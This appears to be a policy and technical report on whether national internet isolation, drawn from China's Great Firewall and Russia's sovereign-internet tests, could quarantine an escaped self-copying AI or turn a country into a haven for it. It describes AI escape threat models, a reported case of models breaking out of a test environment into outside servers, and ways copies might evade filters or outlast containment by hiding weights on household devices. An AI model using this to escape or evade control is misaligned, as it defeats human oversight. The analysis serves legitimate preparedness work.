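# National internet isolation and escaped AI: quarantine or haven

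## What it means to cut a country off the internet, and why escaped AI raises the question

A state isolates its internet when it cuts or severely filters the links between its own networks and the rest of the internet. *What Is the Internet Core* (2023), a slide deck on internet measurement, lists Iraq and Sudan disconnecting to stop students cheating in exams, and Egypt and Sudan disconnecting amid protests. China, Russia and Iran have each built permanent systems for cutting or filtering these links.

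People who plan for AI accidents have recently begun to consider isolation for a different reason. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists network segmentation (dividing networks so that traffic cannot pass between the parts) among the emergency responses to an AI system that nobody controls. For the most serious accidents, it adds "cross-border infrastructure decoupling".

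An escaped AI system is running on computers that its developer does not control, and it is copying itself from machine to machine across several countries. One government orders its telecom companies to close every network link across the border. The effect of that order depends on whether the AI is already inside. If no copy has arrived, the closed border may protect the country by keeping the AI out. If forty copies have arrived, engineers and security firms abroad can no longer reach them through the network, and only people inside the country can deal with them.

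### How countries connect

The internet consists of separately run networks whose owners have agreed to pass traffic to one another. An autonomous system is a network, or group of networks, that one organisation runs under one routing policy. Phone companies have them, and so does a car manufacturer in Iran. There were around 70,000 autonomous systems when *The geopolitics behind the routes data travels* (Salamatian, Douzet and colleagues, 2019) mapped their connections.

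Routers, the machines that forward traffic, use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring systems which addresses they can reach. A message crosses the world along a chain of these announcements. Much of its path depends on money. Small networks pay larger ones to carry their traffic, which is called transit, while networks of similar size often swap traffic for free, which is called peering. A connection needs a cable, but two networks joined by one still exchange no traffic if neither announces a route to the other.

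This lets a government disconnect a country without cutting cables. Operators can withdraw their route announcements, which leaves the rest of the world with no path to their addresses. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), a guide for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, cites data showing that about three quarters of Gabon's address space disappeared from global routing in this way during a coup attempt in January 2019. Operators can also instruct border routers to drop all traffic to and from listed networks, which engineers call null routing. Both methods take a while to spread from router to router, and their effects can reach further than intended. When Pakistan Telecom changed its routes in 2008 to block YouTube at home, the change spread across the internet and took the site down worldwide for hours.

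A gateway is a point where a country's networks connect to foreign ones, through a link such as a submarine cable, a fibre over a land border or a satellite uplink. Björksten observes that a complete cut-off takes more work when a country has more of these links, and ownership also matters. In 2019 two state-controlled autonomous systems connected most of Iran's traffic to the rest of the world. Salamatian and colleagues counted 79 connections between Iranian and foreign networks and 643 among Iranian ones, compared with 395 foreign and 326 domestic connections for Israel.

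What still works behind a closed gateway depends partly on whether the country has an exchange point, where internet providers hand traffic directly to each other. *Where is My Next Hop?* (2017) describes four Indian Ocean territories (Mayotte, Madagascar, Réunion and Mauritius) that share a submarine cable system and each have an exchange point. Without one, a message between customers of rival providers on the same island may have to travel abroad and back, and would then fail if the cable did.

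The other is the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into numerical internet addresses through a hierarchy with a small, fixed set of root servers at the top. A phone that cannot look up a name cannot open the website of a shop across the street, even if every wire between them is intact. According to *The User Perspective on Island-Ready 6G Communication* (2025), the early internet could run in disconnected pieces but lost that ability as operators centralised functions such as name lookup. So a government that wants a domestic network, one whose services keep working when foreign links are cut, has to arrange beforehand for local copies of whatever those services normally fetch from abroad.

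Some connections bypass the gateways. A satellite terminal such as Starlink's can connect a user to the internet without going through a national operator. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) adds foreign SIM cards used near a border, mesh networks (devices that relay messages directly from one to the next) and VPNs, which send traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a computer elsewhere. People have used all of these during shutdowns, with mixed success, but a VPN stops working once no traffic crosses the border. Any connection that stays open during isolation, permitted or not, is a leak.

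### Four degrees of isolation

Isolation comes in degrees, and they differ in what still crosses the border and in what still runs at home.

| Degree | What still works | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Everything except what the border equipment recognises and blocks | The state itself; foreign networks can also filter traffic that passes through them |
| Allowlisting | Nothing foreign except listed sites, services or users | The state itself; outsiders only if they all apply the same list |
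| Disconnection with the domestic network running | Services at home, but no foreign ones | The state itself; outsiders can cut the links but cannot make the domestic network work |
| Total blackout | Nothing, abroad or at home | The state itself; outsiders only by disabling power or equipment inside the country |

Filtering is the everyday form of internet isolation. Simple filters check the source, destination and name attached to traffic. Deep packet inspection also examines the traffic's content and pattern, so it can detect, for example, a VPN that an address filter would let through. Björksten notes that when each internet provider does its own filtering, the result is patchy because companies carry out the same order differently.

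Filtering can also affect people outside the country that orders it. Acharya, Chakravarty and Gosain (2018) found in *Few Throats to Choke* that international traffic is concentrated in a fairly small set of autonomous systems. Some of these are in countries that censor heavily, so users in other countries can have their traffic filtered in transit. A blackout can also be caused from abroad. In the winters of 2015 and 2016, a hacker group linked to Russia caused power cuts in Ukraine that also took down communications networks.

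Existing classifications sort shutdowns differently. Björksten sorts them by technical method, eight in all, from cutting power to throttling (deliberately slowing traffic). Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute distinguish blackouts, network shutdowns, blocked platforms and slowdowns. Both schemes grew out of concern for people who lose their means of communication, which influenced how they categorize shutdowns. Björksten, for example, counts blocking WhatsApp as a shutdown, because people use it to talk to one another, but counts blocking Wikipedia only as censorship. That distinction doesn't matter for a program that is copying itself, which can use any channel that carries a file, so the table ranks isolation by what gets through.

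Real cuts do not always fit in one row. Cui's *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* reports that during Iran's shutdown of June 2025, most Iranian networks stayed visible in global routing while the web, email and VPN services inside them became unreachable from abroad, so anyone who checked only the routing tables would have thought the country was online.

In *What Is The Internet?*, Baltra and Heidemann (2021) distinguish islands from peninsulas. An island is a group of computers cut off from the main body of the internet, and a peninsula is a place with lasting but partial connectivity. They found peninsulas to be about as common as outright outages. Most were brief routing faults, but 7 per cent of peninsula events made up 90 per cent of all the time that peninsulas lasted, which suggests that these long events resulted from deliberate policies kept in place for weeks or longer.

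### Isolating oneself and being cut off

Baltra and Heidemann conclude that no single country can claim to be the internet, though any country can choose to leave it. A country can also be pushed out. The 2023 slides list both states that disconnect themselves and a state whose neighbours "de-peer" it over sanctions, meaning that their networks stop exchanging traffic with its networks.

Self-isolation and exclusion by other countries may look the same to an ordinary user, but they work differently. A government that isolates itself gives orders to companies under its own law. It can prepare a domestic network in advance, exempt its ministries and banks, and reconnect when it chooses. Exclusion from outside requires far more agreement. Routing protocols redirect traffic when a path closes, so a single neighbouring network whose operator is willing to carry that traffic can keep the excluded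 country online, perhaps slowly. A wartime enemy may destroy cables instead, which requires no agreement but leaves satellites and any surviving land routes.

The excluded government still runs its own gateways and has strong reasons to look for new connections. Those who cut it off gain no authority over the computers inside the country, which matters when the aim is to remove an escaped AI from them.

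### What counts as an escaped AI

An escaped AI is an AI system that runs outside its developer's control, on machines the developer does not run, and that can copy itself. To move to another machine, it mainly needs to transfer its weights, the file of numbers that constitutes a trained model, but that file alone is not enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. Under the definition in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the system must also be able to maintain its copies. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that models could not yet do this reliably,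 and gave the identity checks for renting cloud computers as an example of an obstacle.

An AI agent that attacks outside computers while its model still runs on the developer's machines has not escaped in this sense, because the developer can still switch it off. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story in Gulf News, describes how OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. It then quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, on how a system might go further by finding outside hardware to run on, where the developer could not unplug it.

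Some researchers in the same story object to the phrase "rogue AI". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the test environment's security was lax. He may well be right about what happened in July, but the definition of an escaped AI doesn't depend on this. It concerns only where a system runs, whether it can copy itself and who can stop it.

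Policy writing more often uses the term "loss of control", which can apply to an AI that has not escaped. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, applies it wherever human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares with other definitions, describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

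Under the 2026 safety report's definition of loss of control, which Gruetzemacher adopts, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. An escaped AI that an administrator deletes the next morning therefore doesn't meet the definition. Loss of control can also happen without an escape, for example if a society relies on AI so heavily that it can no longer switch it off.

### Stopping the spread and removing the copies

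Removing an escaped AI means finding and deleting every copy, whether running or stored. Stopping its spread means only that no more machines receive a copy. Closing a network link can stop the spread across that link, but it deletes no copies, just as unplugging a computer's network cable leaves its hard drive unchanged.

Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes containment from threat neutralization. In this framework, containment includes shutting down data centres and power supplies as well as stopping the spread, but it too allows the AI to survive as long as it cannot operate freely. Neutralization eliminates the threat and must come before anyone lifts containment, or conditions will return to what they were at the start.

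Gruetzemacher describes how a copy of an AI might outlast the emergency. The AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When news reports show governments relaxing their measures, the program restarts the model from the scattered pieces. Gruetzemacher concedes that this might need excessive computation and run very slowly. Still, a stored copy needs no foreign connection while dormant.

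Quarantine is isolation used to keep an escaped AI from crossing a border. A country may close its links to keep copies out or, if it already has them, to keep them in, in which case its neighbours may also cut it off. The isolation must be strict, because a leak that carries ordinary messages may also carry an AI. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe this difficulty even within the United States, where forcing an AI off the network would require officials to reach transit providers, internet exchanges and the companies that rent out space for other people's servers, and any path they missed would be a problem.

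A haven is a territory where copies of an escaped AI survive because outsiders who want them removed cannot reach them and people inside who could remove them do not. An isolated country is not a haven if its own engineers hunt down the copies. A country with open links can still be one if its government shields the machines and outsiders have no other way to reach them. Isolation makes it harder for outsiders to act because it removes the network access they would otherwise use. Whether people inside act depends on whether they know the copies are there, whether they have the skill to find them, and what their government wants.

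## China's Great Firewall: a filtered border that stays open

Filtering is the mildest of the four degrees of isolation, and China runs one of the world's most elaborate filtering systems, which outsiders call the Great Firewall. Several agencies and contractors build and run its many devices, which inspect traffic as it enters or leaves the country. People in China cannot open Google or the *New York Times* over an ordinary connection, but the same cables carry factory orders, software updates and video calls all day. Whether such a border could quarantine an escaped AI depends on whether equipment built to block certain websites could also detect a program's copies or messages.

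Three state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, handle almost all of China's international traffic, so the government can inspect it at a few gateways. The Firewall does not inspect traffic that stays inside the country. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, located one of these inspection points. From a rented server in Zhengzhou, they sent packets that would expire after a set number of hops (steps from one router to the next), and raised the number until a forged reply came back. That happened at the seventh hop, in China Unicom's national backbone.

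China manages its blocklists centrally, so it can apply a new rule across the whole border. The authorities in India and Russia leave filtering to regional internet providers, which can make it patchy, according to *Mind the IP Gap* (2025).

### How the Firewall treats a connection

When someone in Guangzhou tries to open a banned foreign newspaper's website, their phone first sends a DNS query for the site's address. A device beside the route reads the query, finds the name on its list and sends back a forged answer with a wrong address. The genuine answer may still arrive, but by then the phone has usually accepted the false one. Researchers documented this method as early as 2002, when the Firewall used a single false address. It now uses a large, changing pool of them.

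DNS measurements show that the Firewall's blocking is both extensive and careless. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021) describes GFWatch, a system that sends queries from outside China and checks the results on machines inside. Over nine months it tested an average of 411 million names a day and found 311,000 for which the Firewall gave false answers. About 41,000 of those were blocked by mistake, according to a news account of the study, *China’s Great Firewall is blocking around 311k domains, 41k by accident*. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues later found one likely source of such mistakes in the rules for site names. Nearly 4 per cent of the rules they inferred matched any name that began with the listed one, probably because someone had left out the symbol that ends the pattern.

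*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) reports that the forged answers have also appeared in the public DNS services of Google and Cloudflare, which people around the world use.

If the phone gets the right address anyway, the Firewall may block that address, so nothing sent there arrives. This can also block thousands of unrelated sites that share the address.

Otherwise the phone connects and begins to set up encryption. Most websites now use TLS, the standard that protects web traffic, but the phone's opening TLS message normally names the site in readable text so that a server hosting many sites can tell which one the visitor wants. The Firewall reads that name and, if it is on its list, sends forged reset packets to both the phone and the server. Computers normally send resets to abandon a connection, and each side takes the forgery as coming from the other. Wu,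 Zohaib and colleagues distinguished three types of device by small differences in their forged packets. All three then blocked new connections from the same client to the same port on the same server for 180 seconds.

Since April 2024 the Firewall has done the same for QUIC, a newer protocol that many websites use to load faster. QUIC encrypts even its first packet, but any observer can work out the key from the packet, as Zohaib, Zao and colleagues explain in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*.

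Some tools for getting past the Firewall encrypt every byte, which leaves no site name to read. In November 2021 the Firewall began to detect this traffic by its statistical pattern. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule by experiment in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*. They sent messages from servers in Beijing to San Francisco, each made of one byte repeated 100 times, and tried all 256 possible bytes. Forty of the bytes triggered blocking, and all forty had exactly four 1s among their eight bits.

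Encrypted data looks random, so about half of its bits are 1s. Ordinary traffic contains padding and readable text, which usually push the share away from half. In further tests, the Firewall blocked messages that averaged between 3.4 and 4.6 ones per byte, unless they contained enough readable text or began like a standard web connection. The opening message from Google's Chrome browser averages 1.56. The designers had listed some features of normal traffic and blocked whatever lacked all of them, rather than trying to define the forbidden tools.

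A rule like that also blocks ordinary traffic. In the researchers' test on a university network in Colorado, it would have blocked about 0.6 per cent of all connections. Possibly to limit the damage, the Firewall applied the rule to only about 26 per cent of connections, and only to those heading for the address ranges of popular data centres. According to Wu's slides on the same research, this blocking stopped on 15 March 2023. It had started two days before a major Communist Party meeting, and it ended two days after the annual session of the national legislature. The dates show that the operators can turn such a disruptive filter on and off, but they don't prove a political motive.

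Since at least 2011, the Firewall has also connected to foreign servers that look suspicious and sent them test messages to see whether they respond like a circumvention tool. It blocks those that do.

### What it stops and what it lets through

In July 2024 Wu, Zohaib and colleagues tested the names of the 10,000 most popular websites on a standard ranking. They sent the opening message of an encrypted connection, naming each site in turn, from servers in seven Chinese cities to machines they controlled in the United States and Singapore. They stopped both ends from sending connection resets, so any reset that arrived had to come from a device in between.

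The Firewall reset connections for about 479 of the names and let the other 95 per cent through. That share overstates how much of the web is open, because the test did not cover forged DNS answers or blocked addresses. Still, in a much larger weekly test of 227 million names, the Firewall blocked only 741,542, about a third of one per cent, at any time between December 2023 and March 2025.

Blocking also depends on the direction of traffic. When the researchers sent the same 10,000 names into China from the United States, the Firewall generally blocked only 411. It blocked google.com, nyt.com and docker.com only on the way out. In a sample from the top million websites, pornography made up 29 per cent of the sites on the Firewall's list and news 18 per cent. These findings fit a system meant mainly to keep people in China from reaching particular foreign material.

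China lets business traffic through because blocking it would be ruinously expensive. Companies can lease private international lines from the state carriers for internal use, and cars and phones in China exchange data with their makers' servers abroad. Research measuring the firewall also gets through. For *A Wall Behind A Wall*, researchers rented Chinese cloud servers in the name of a team member who was neither a citizen nor a resident, ran tests on them for months, and received no complaints from the cloud companies. They registered with accurate identity details, which an escaped AI would have to fake, steal or do without.

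### What harder cuts have looked like

China has occasionally gone much further than filtering. The longest case was in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 22 million people. After deadly riots in its capital, Ürümqi, in July 2009, the authorities cut the region's internet off from the rest of China and the world, and suspended text messages and international calls. Local government sites, banks and some other services inside the region kept working, as they would in a national disconnection that left the domestic network running.

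In late December the authorities allowed access to two state news sites, and they added more in the following weeks, so Xinjiang spent part of its isolation on an allowlist. Normal service, with the usual filtering, returned in May 2010, after more than ten months. Before then, some residents took trains to the neighbouring province of Gansu to read their email, and they could have carried data on a memory stick.

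The government's reasons in Xinjiang were clear, but nobody outside the system has explained why the Firewall broke nearly all encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world on 20 August 2025. The disruption lasted about 74 minutes, from 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Mingshi Wu, 2025) reports tests made during the disruption. A port is a number that tells a computer which service a connection is for, and encrypted websites normally use port 443. The Firewall sent forged resets to every connection on that port that Wu tested, whatever the site.

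Other ports stayed open, including port 80 for unencrypted websites and port 22 for remote login. Wu's check of the ports was only partial because the blocking ended before a full scan started. The block affected connections in both directions. Either the opening packet or the foreign server's reply triggered the resets on a connection from China, but only the Chinese server's reply did on a connection from abroad.

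The outage also interrupted services that Apple and Tesla run from servers abroad. CircleID's *China Temporarily Cuts Itself Off from the Global Internet* notes that no politically sensitive event explained it. The forged packets matched no catalogued device, and Wu concluded that they came from either a new device or a known one with a new or faulty configuration. An accident seems at least as likely as a rehearsal, given the hour and the lack of an announcement. Either way, the border equipment can cut off most of the foreign web very quickly while the routes stay up.

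Filtering has also appeared inside the country. In August 2023 users in Henan began to report that they could not open websites that worked elsewhere in China. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues rented servers there and found a separate filter on traffic leaving the province, including traffic to other Chinese cities. It sat two hops closer to their server than the national Firewall and had its own blocklist. Of the 10,000 popular names, it blocked 122 on average between Henan and other parts of China. On connections going abroad, the two filters together blocked 594.

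Henan's filter was cruder and far more aggressive than the national system. Over the long test it blocked 4.2 million names, more than five times as many, and the two lists overlapped by less than 9 per cent. On some days it blocked all 5,334 Australian company addresses that the researchers tried, and later unblocked them. Half of the sites on its list stayed there for 21 days or less, whereas more than half of those on the national list stayed for the entire period. But from the format of traffic on an American university network, the researchers estimated that Henan's filter could act on only about a fifth of the connections it was supposed to stop.

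It is unclear how many provinces do this. The study found no provincial filter in the six other cities it tested, and in Henan it covered only one internet provider. Radio Free Asia (2025) quotes a network engineer in neighbouring Hebei as saying that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang have run similar systems for at least four years. This is one man's account, but the study tested none of those places, so it doesn't contradict him. Internal filters matter more to an escaped AI than the patchy evidence for them suggests, because they inspect traffic that never reaches the national border.

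### Selling the system abroad

Much of what outsiders know about the Firewall's construction comes from about 600 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages that were leaked on 11 September 2025. The files came from Geedge Networks, a company whose chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is widely known as the father of the Great Firewall, and from MESA, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* lists the foreign customers as Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and at least one country that the documents do not identify.

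Journalists and human rights groups had already spent most of a year working on more than 100,000 of the documents, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). The documents describe something close to a ready-made national filter. Its centre is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, which DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025) describes as a modular system that inspects traffic, intercepts encrypted sessions and applies one set of rules from a central point. Daily Security Review reports that the plans also cover rapid shutdowns and the tracking of individuals. In Pakistan, Geedge supplied the software for the latest version of the national Web Monitoring System, while an international chain of other companies supplied the hardware.

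InterSecLab, a research group that worked on the documents, argues that the vendors use what they learn from each foreign installation to improve the product for all its users. So a government can now buy a Firewall instead of spending two decades building its own, although it still needs control of its gateways for the traffic to reach the equipment.

Geedge also sells within China. The files mention work for the governments of Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu, and Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* says that the company has set up provincial systems independent of the national one. According to NewEurasia's article on the leak, the Jiangsu project was for detecting scams rather than for censorship. That may be why the Henan study found no provincial filter in tests from Jiangsu's capital.

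It was not clear from the leak at first how far Geedge's product was part of the Firewall itself. In August 2026 Ablove, Walker and colleagues reported in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* that they had rebuilt the Tiangou gateway from the leaked code and run it. Its random number generators and its quirks in reading traffic left recognisable traces, which they also found in the Great Firewall. Cimpanu (2026), in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, describes the product as one of the Firewall's three known filtering capabilities. A researcher quoted by Cimpanu makes the narrower claim that one of the three known devices that forge DNS answers matches Geedge's code.

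As of that month, the Firewall still combined parts from several suppliers. The researchers found core components written in a programming language that makes dangerous memory errors easy, code copied from third parties, and a case in which a routine database update made the main program restart. The filters are computers on a network, so an AI that is good at finding software flaws could attack them like any others.

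Outside measurements of the Firewall find only the names that researchers thought to test. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) have extracted 6.9 million names from the leaked files to compare with the standard test lists. The comparison may show how much earlier counts missed.

### Would the border recognise an AI?

In its present form, the Firewall probably would not stop an escaped AI from crossing the border. It sorts traffic by name, address, port and the look of the first few packets, none of which is a property of a model. If an escaped AI sent its weights to a cloud server in Shanghai over an ordinary encrypted connection, the border devices could detect two addresses, perhaps a site name, and a large amount of unreadable data. Unless one of the addresses or names was already on a list, nothing documented about the Firewall suggests that it would interfere. Computer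 worms, which are far easier to recognise than a new AI, have reached Chinese networks while the Firewall was running.

The Tiangou gateway can intercept encrypted sessions when one end of the connection accepts a certificate from whoever runs the gateway. A government can impose that on office computers and perhaps on phones, but it could hardly count on a machine run by an escaped AI to accept the certificate. Even a device that could read the file of weights would need something to compare it with, such as a fingerprint of those exact weights from the developer.

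Size is a better clue than content for spotting a transfer of model weights, since weights are much bigger than a web page. The published studies don't describe any part of the Firewall that blocks by volume, but the government could add such a rule. The rule would also affect every company that sends backups or video across the border, so the government would probably end up with an allowlist for large transfers, making the border much stricter than it is now.

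Messages between copies would be harder still to catch, because they can be short and would make up very little of the total traffic. If the rule for fully encrypted traffic flagged 0.6 per cent of 100 million ordinary connections, it would raise 600,000 false alarms. If a further 1,000 connections belonged to an AI and the rule caught every one, which is optimistic, there would still be 600 false alarms for each real one.

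The filter would soon catch two machines that kept exchanging a forbidden kind of traffic, even though each connection has only a 26 per cent chance of being inspected. The probability that *n* connections in a row all escape inspection is 0.74ⁿ, or about 5 per cent for ten connections. The penalty, however, is a three-minute block on the client's connections to one port of one server. This works on people, who give up on a page that won't load, but a program can wait until the block ends.

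The Firewall would be much more useful once somebody had found the AI by other means. With a list of the addresses where copies were running, China could quickly block them along the whole border. Copies already inside could still spread between Chinese data centres without crossing the border. To slow that, the authorities would need better filters than Henan's in every province, or a cut like Xinjiang's.

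The Firewall also does little to keep foreign engineers away from an infected machine. Most connections into China pass, so outsiders could usually reach the machine, but they would have no authority to remove a copy from it. The filtered border is therefore a poor quarantine, and it adds little to whatever shelter Chinese law and policy already provide. A government that wanted a real quarantine would have to block traffic thoroughly and accept far more damage to trade than it does now. The interruption of August 2025 broke nearly every encrypted website and disrupted Apple and Tesla, but it left open the port that administrators use to log in to distant machines and copy files between them.

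## Russia's disconnection tests and the law behind them

In 2018 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked millions of internet addresses to try to stop people using the messaging app Telegram. Peterstam (2026) recounts in *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet* that supermarket scanners, ticket bookings and government websites failed, while Telegram kept working almost as before. The authorities lifted the ban in 2020. Copies of an escaped AI that moved between rented servers would be a similar target, and a regulator that could only block addresses would probably disrupt ordinary services more than the AI.

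The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the Russian internet as a collection of networks, in contrast to China's more centralised, government-built system. Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, had no equivalent of the few state gateways where China inspects foreign traffic. In 2019 Russia passed a law to bring its networks under central control, and the authorities have since held several exercises to test whether the country could manage without foreign connections.

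### The "sovereign internet" law

The law, which amends older ones, took effect in November 2019. Its official purpose is defensive. According to a Reuters report on TechCentral, a South African news site, the government was responding to the "aggressive nature" of American cybersecurity strategy. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that the Runet, the Russian part of the internet, had to keep working if other countries switched off servers outside Russia's control.

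Every internet provider must install filtering boxes on its network. The state supplies them for free, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and controls them. Russians call them TSPU, an abbreviation of "technical means of countering threats". They use deep packet inspection to recognise and block traffic, and the authorities can also use them for complete shutdowns, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia*. Roskomnadzor first used them in 2021, to slow Twitter down until pictures took several minutes to load. Because the boxes are inside providers' networks, they could in principle also filter traffic between two Russian cities, as the provincial filter in Henan does in China.

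The law also gives Roskomnadzor control of routing in an emergency. According to CircleID (2019), those who must cooperate include telecom operators, exchange points, holders of autonomous system numbers and anyone who owns a line across the border. Roskomnadzor keeps registers of the last three groups. Providers are supposed to exchange traffic only at registered exchange points, which must turn away providers that Roskomnadzor has not approved.

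Domain name lookup also has to work without foreign servers. Internet Society's *Russia's National DNS* explains that every operator with an autonomous system number has had to use a national DNS since January 2021. Operators can use a local root server with a government-approved copy of the top of the naming hierarchy, or send their queries to a public Russian service. The authorities have fined several companies for failing to connect. They can also use the system to restrict access to sites. In February 2026, Roskomnadzor tested a restriction on YouTube by deleting it from the national DNS, according to Rodeheffer's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control*.

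The law requires yearly exercises. Epifanova (2020), in *Deciphering Russia's "Sovereign Internet Law"*, expected full implementation of the law to be extremely difficult, and it has been slow. By 2025 seven providers with ties to the state held more than half of Russia's internet addresses, according to Human Rights Watch, and the total number of providers had fallen. But in October 2026 the digital ministry was still proposing that all traffic from foreign domains should pass through the filtering boxes, which implies that some of it still bypassed them. UA.News reported the proposal in *W Rosji przygotowuje się ograniczenia dotyczące zagranicznego ruchu internetowego dla obywateli*, citing the Russian edition of Forbes.

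### What the tests showed

The first exercise ended on 23 December 2019. The communications ministry had said beforehand that it would work only on "selected segments, stands, and training grounds", as UNIAN reported, and the threats it rehearsed that day concerned the electricity industry. Many later accounts nonetheless treat the exercise as a national disconnection, including Cyber Law Toolkit's *Russia's sovereign internet (2019 onward)*, which says Russia "unplugged" its network from the wider internet.

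Alexei Sokolov, the deputy minister in charge, declared that the Russian internet was ready, but his ministry's own presentation reported security weaknesses. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Internet Is Ready for Isolation, Officials Say After Partial Shutdown* (2019) quotes the presentation's finding that simulated attackers succeeded in 62.5 per cent of attempts through SS7, a protocol that telephone networks use to set up calls, and in half of their attempts through Diameter, which does a similar job on newer mobile networks. These figures measure telephone security and don't show whether Russian websites would work without foreign ones.

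On the same day, check-in and booking systems failed at several Russian airlines, and staff had to check passengers in by hand. JAMnews' *Russian internet isolation exercises cause malfunction in airports* attributes the failures to the test, but this remains unconfirmed. The timing fits, though a test on separate networks should not have affected airport systems.

The authorities cancelled the 2020 round because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The next round ran from 15 June to 15 July 2021 and involved the state operator Rostelecom and the four big mobile companies. The Russian news site RBC reported that the round tested "the capabilities of physically disconnecting the Russian section of the internet", a phrase that The Moscow Times' *Russia ‘Successfully Disconnected’ From World Wide Web in Tests* (2021) attributes to an unnamed telecom industry source. Another source said that officials had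 provisionally judged the tests successful, with final results due at the end of August.

The Kremlin confirmed the tests but did not say how long Russia had been offline, if at all, and Reuters could not find out. RBC found no sign of disruption for ordinary users. People would have noticed if a country of that size had spent a month without foreign connections, so any real cut must have been short, partial or both. The tests may also have checked only that the commands to disconnect reached the equipment, without leaving the links down.

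The test on the night of 4–5 July 2023 came closer to what the law's critics had feared. RBC's sources said its purpose was to see how the Runet would hold up if completely disconnected from foreign networks. Roskomnadzor announced that the test had succeeded. Rostelecom, MTS, MegaFon and Beeline, whose networks would have had to carry out such a cut, did not confirm this, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*. The evidence for a complete national cut that night therefore consists of the regulator's statement and RBC's unnamed sources. Experts cited in The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’* (2024) described the earlier Runet trials as unsuccessful and shorter than planned.

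Outside measurements are much better for December 2024, when Roskomnadzor tried to disconnect Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia, three mainly Muslim republics in the North Caucasus, from the foreign internet. NetBlocks, which monitors internet connections around the world, recorded a disruption in Dagestan lasting nearly 24 hours. People lost YouTube, Google, WhatsApp and Telegram, and local media reported that VPNs did not help. Some services from Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, also failed.

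Roskomnadzor said it wanted to know whether Russian infrastructure could keep "key foreign and domestic services" running under outside interference. The test went badly by that standard, since people lost access to both foreign and domestic services. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, suspected that the test was meant to prepare for cutting off Telegram in regions with a history of unrest. If so, the test worked. The authorities had already shut down mobile internet in Ingushetia during protests in 2018.

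Peterstam quotes Ellko, an internet provider in Dagestan, describing a blackout as an exercise with Roskomnadzor to develop "scenarios for disconnecting access to the foreign segment of the internet". He dates the blackout to October 2023, after a mob stormed Makhachkala airport, but Ellko's wording fits the December 2024 test better.

The loss of VPNs in Dagestan would be an obstacle for an AI that needed to reach a machine abroad through a tunnel. But Dagestan is one region, and the test doesn't show that Roskomnadzor could do the same across the whole country at once. The trouble at Yandex suggests that a national version would break a lot inside Russia.

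### The decree of March 2026

New rules for central management took effect on 1 March 2026 and run until 1 March 2032. The decree, Government of Russia's *Об утверждении Правил централизованного управления сетью связи общего пользования* (2025), allows three bodies to identify a threat: the digital ministry, Roskomnadzor and the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic security agency. Roskomnadzor can take control of the networks once it has added the threat to a list. An expert commission can discuss disagreements, but Roskomnadzor approves its members with the consent of the other two bodies. Roskomnadzor is not required to consult the commission, even when using the filtering boxes could stop the internet from working.

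The grounds for central control are broad. They include cyberattacks, the loss of connections with foreign networks, and accidents and overloaded equipment that leave people unable to call the emergency services. They also include access to banned websites and any means of getting round the blocks, so popular VPNs would be enough to justify central control.

No clause in the decree mentions AI. A self-copying program that disrupted telecom networks would fall under the clause on computer attacks, which covers unintentional as well as deliberate effects. An AI that rented servers without disrupting anything would be harder to classify as a threat. But the decree also lists hosting companies missing from the state register as a threat, and an AI trying to avoid identity checks might well rent from one.

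The decree allows Roskomnadzor to change traffic routes and reconfigure network equipment. An operator can cut off foreign traffic by doing either, though the decree's list of remedies doesn't mention isolation. Roskomnadzor can send its instructions by telephone. Operators, exchange points and owners of cross-border lines must carry them out by the deadline or report that they cannot.

If a filtering box stops passing traffic altogether, the operator can route around it after posting a notice on Roskomnadzor's website. If the box runs badly or blocks a lawful site, the operator must also wait for an instruction before bypassing it. A quarantine plan would have to allow for these bypasses, because a box that failed under heavy load might be the only filter on that stretch of network.

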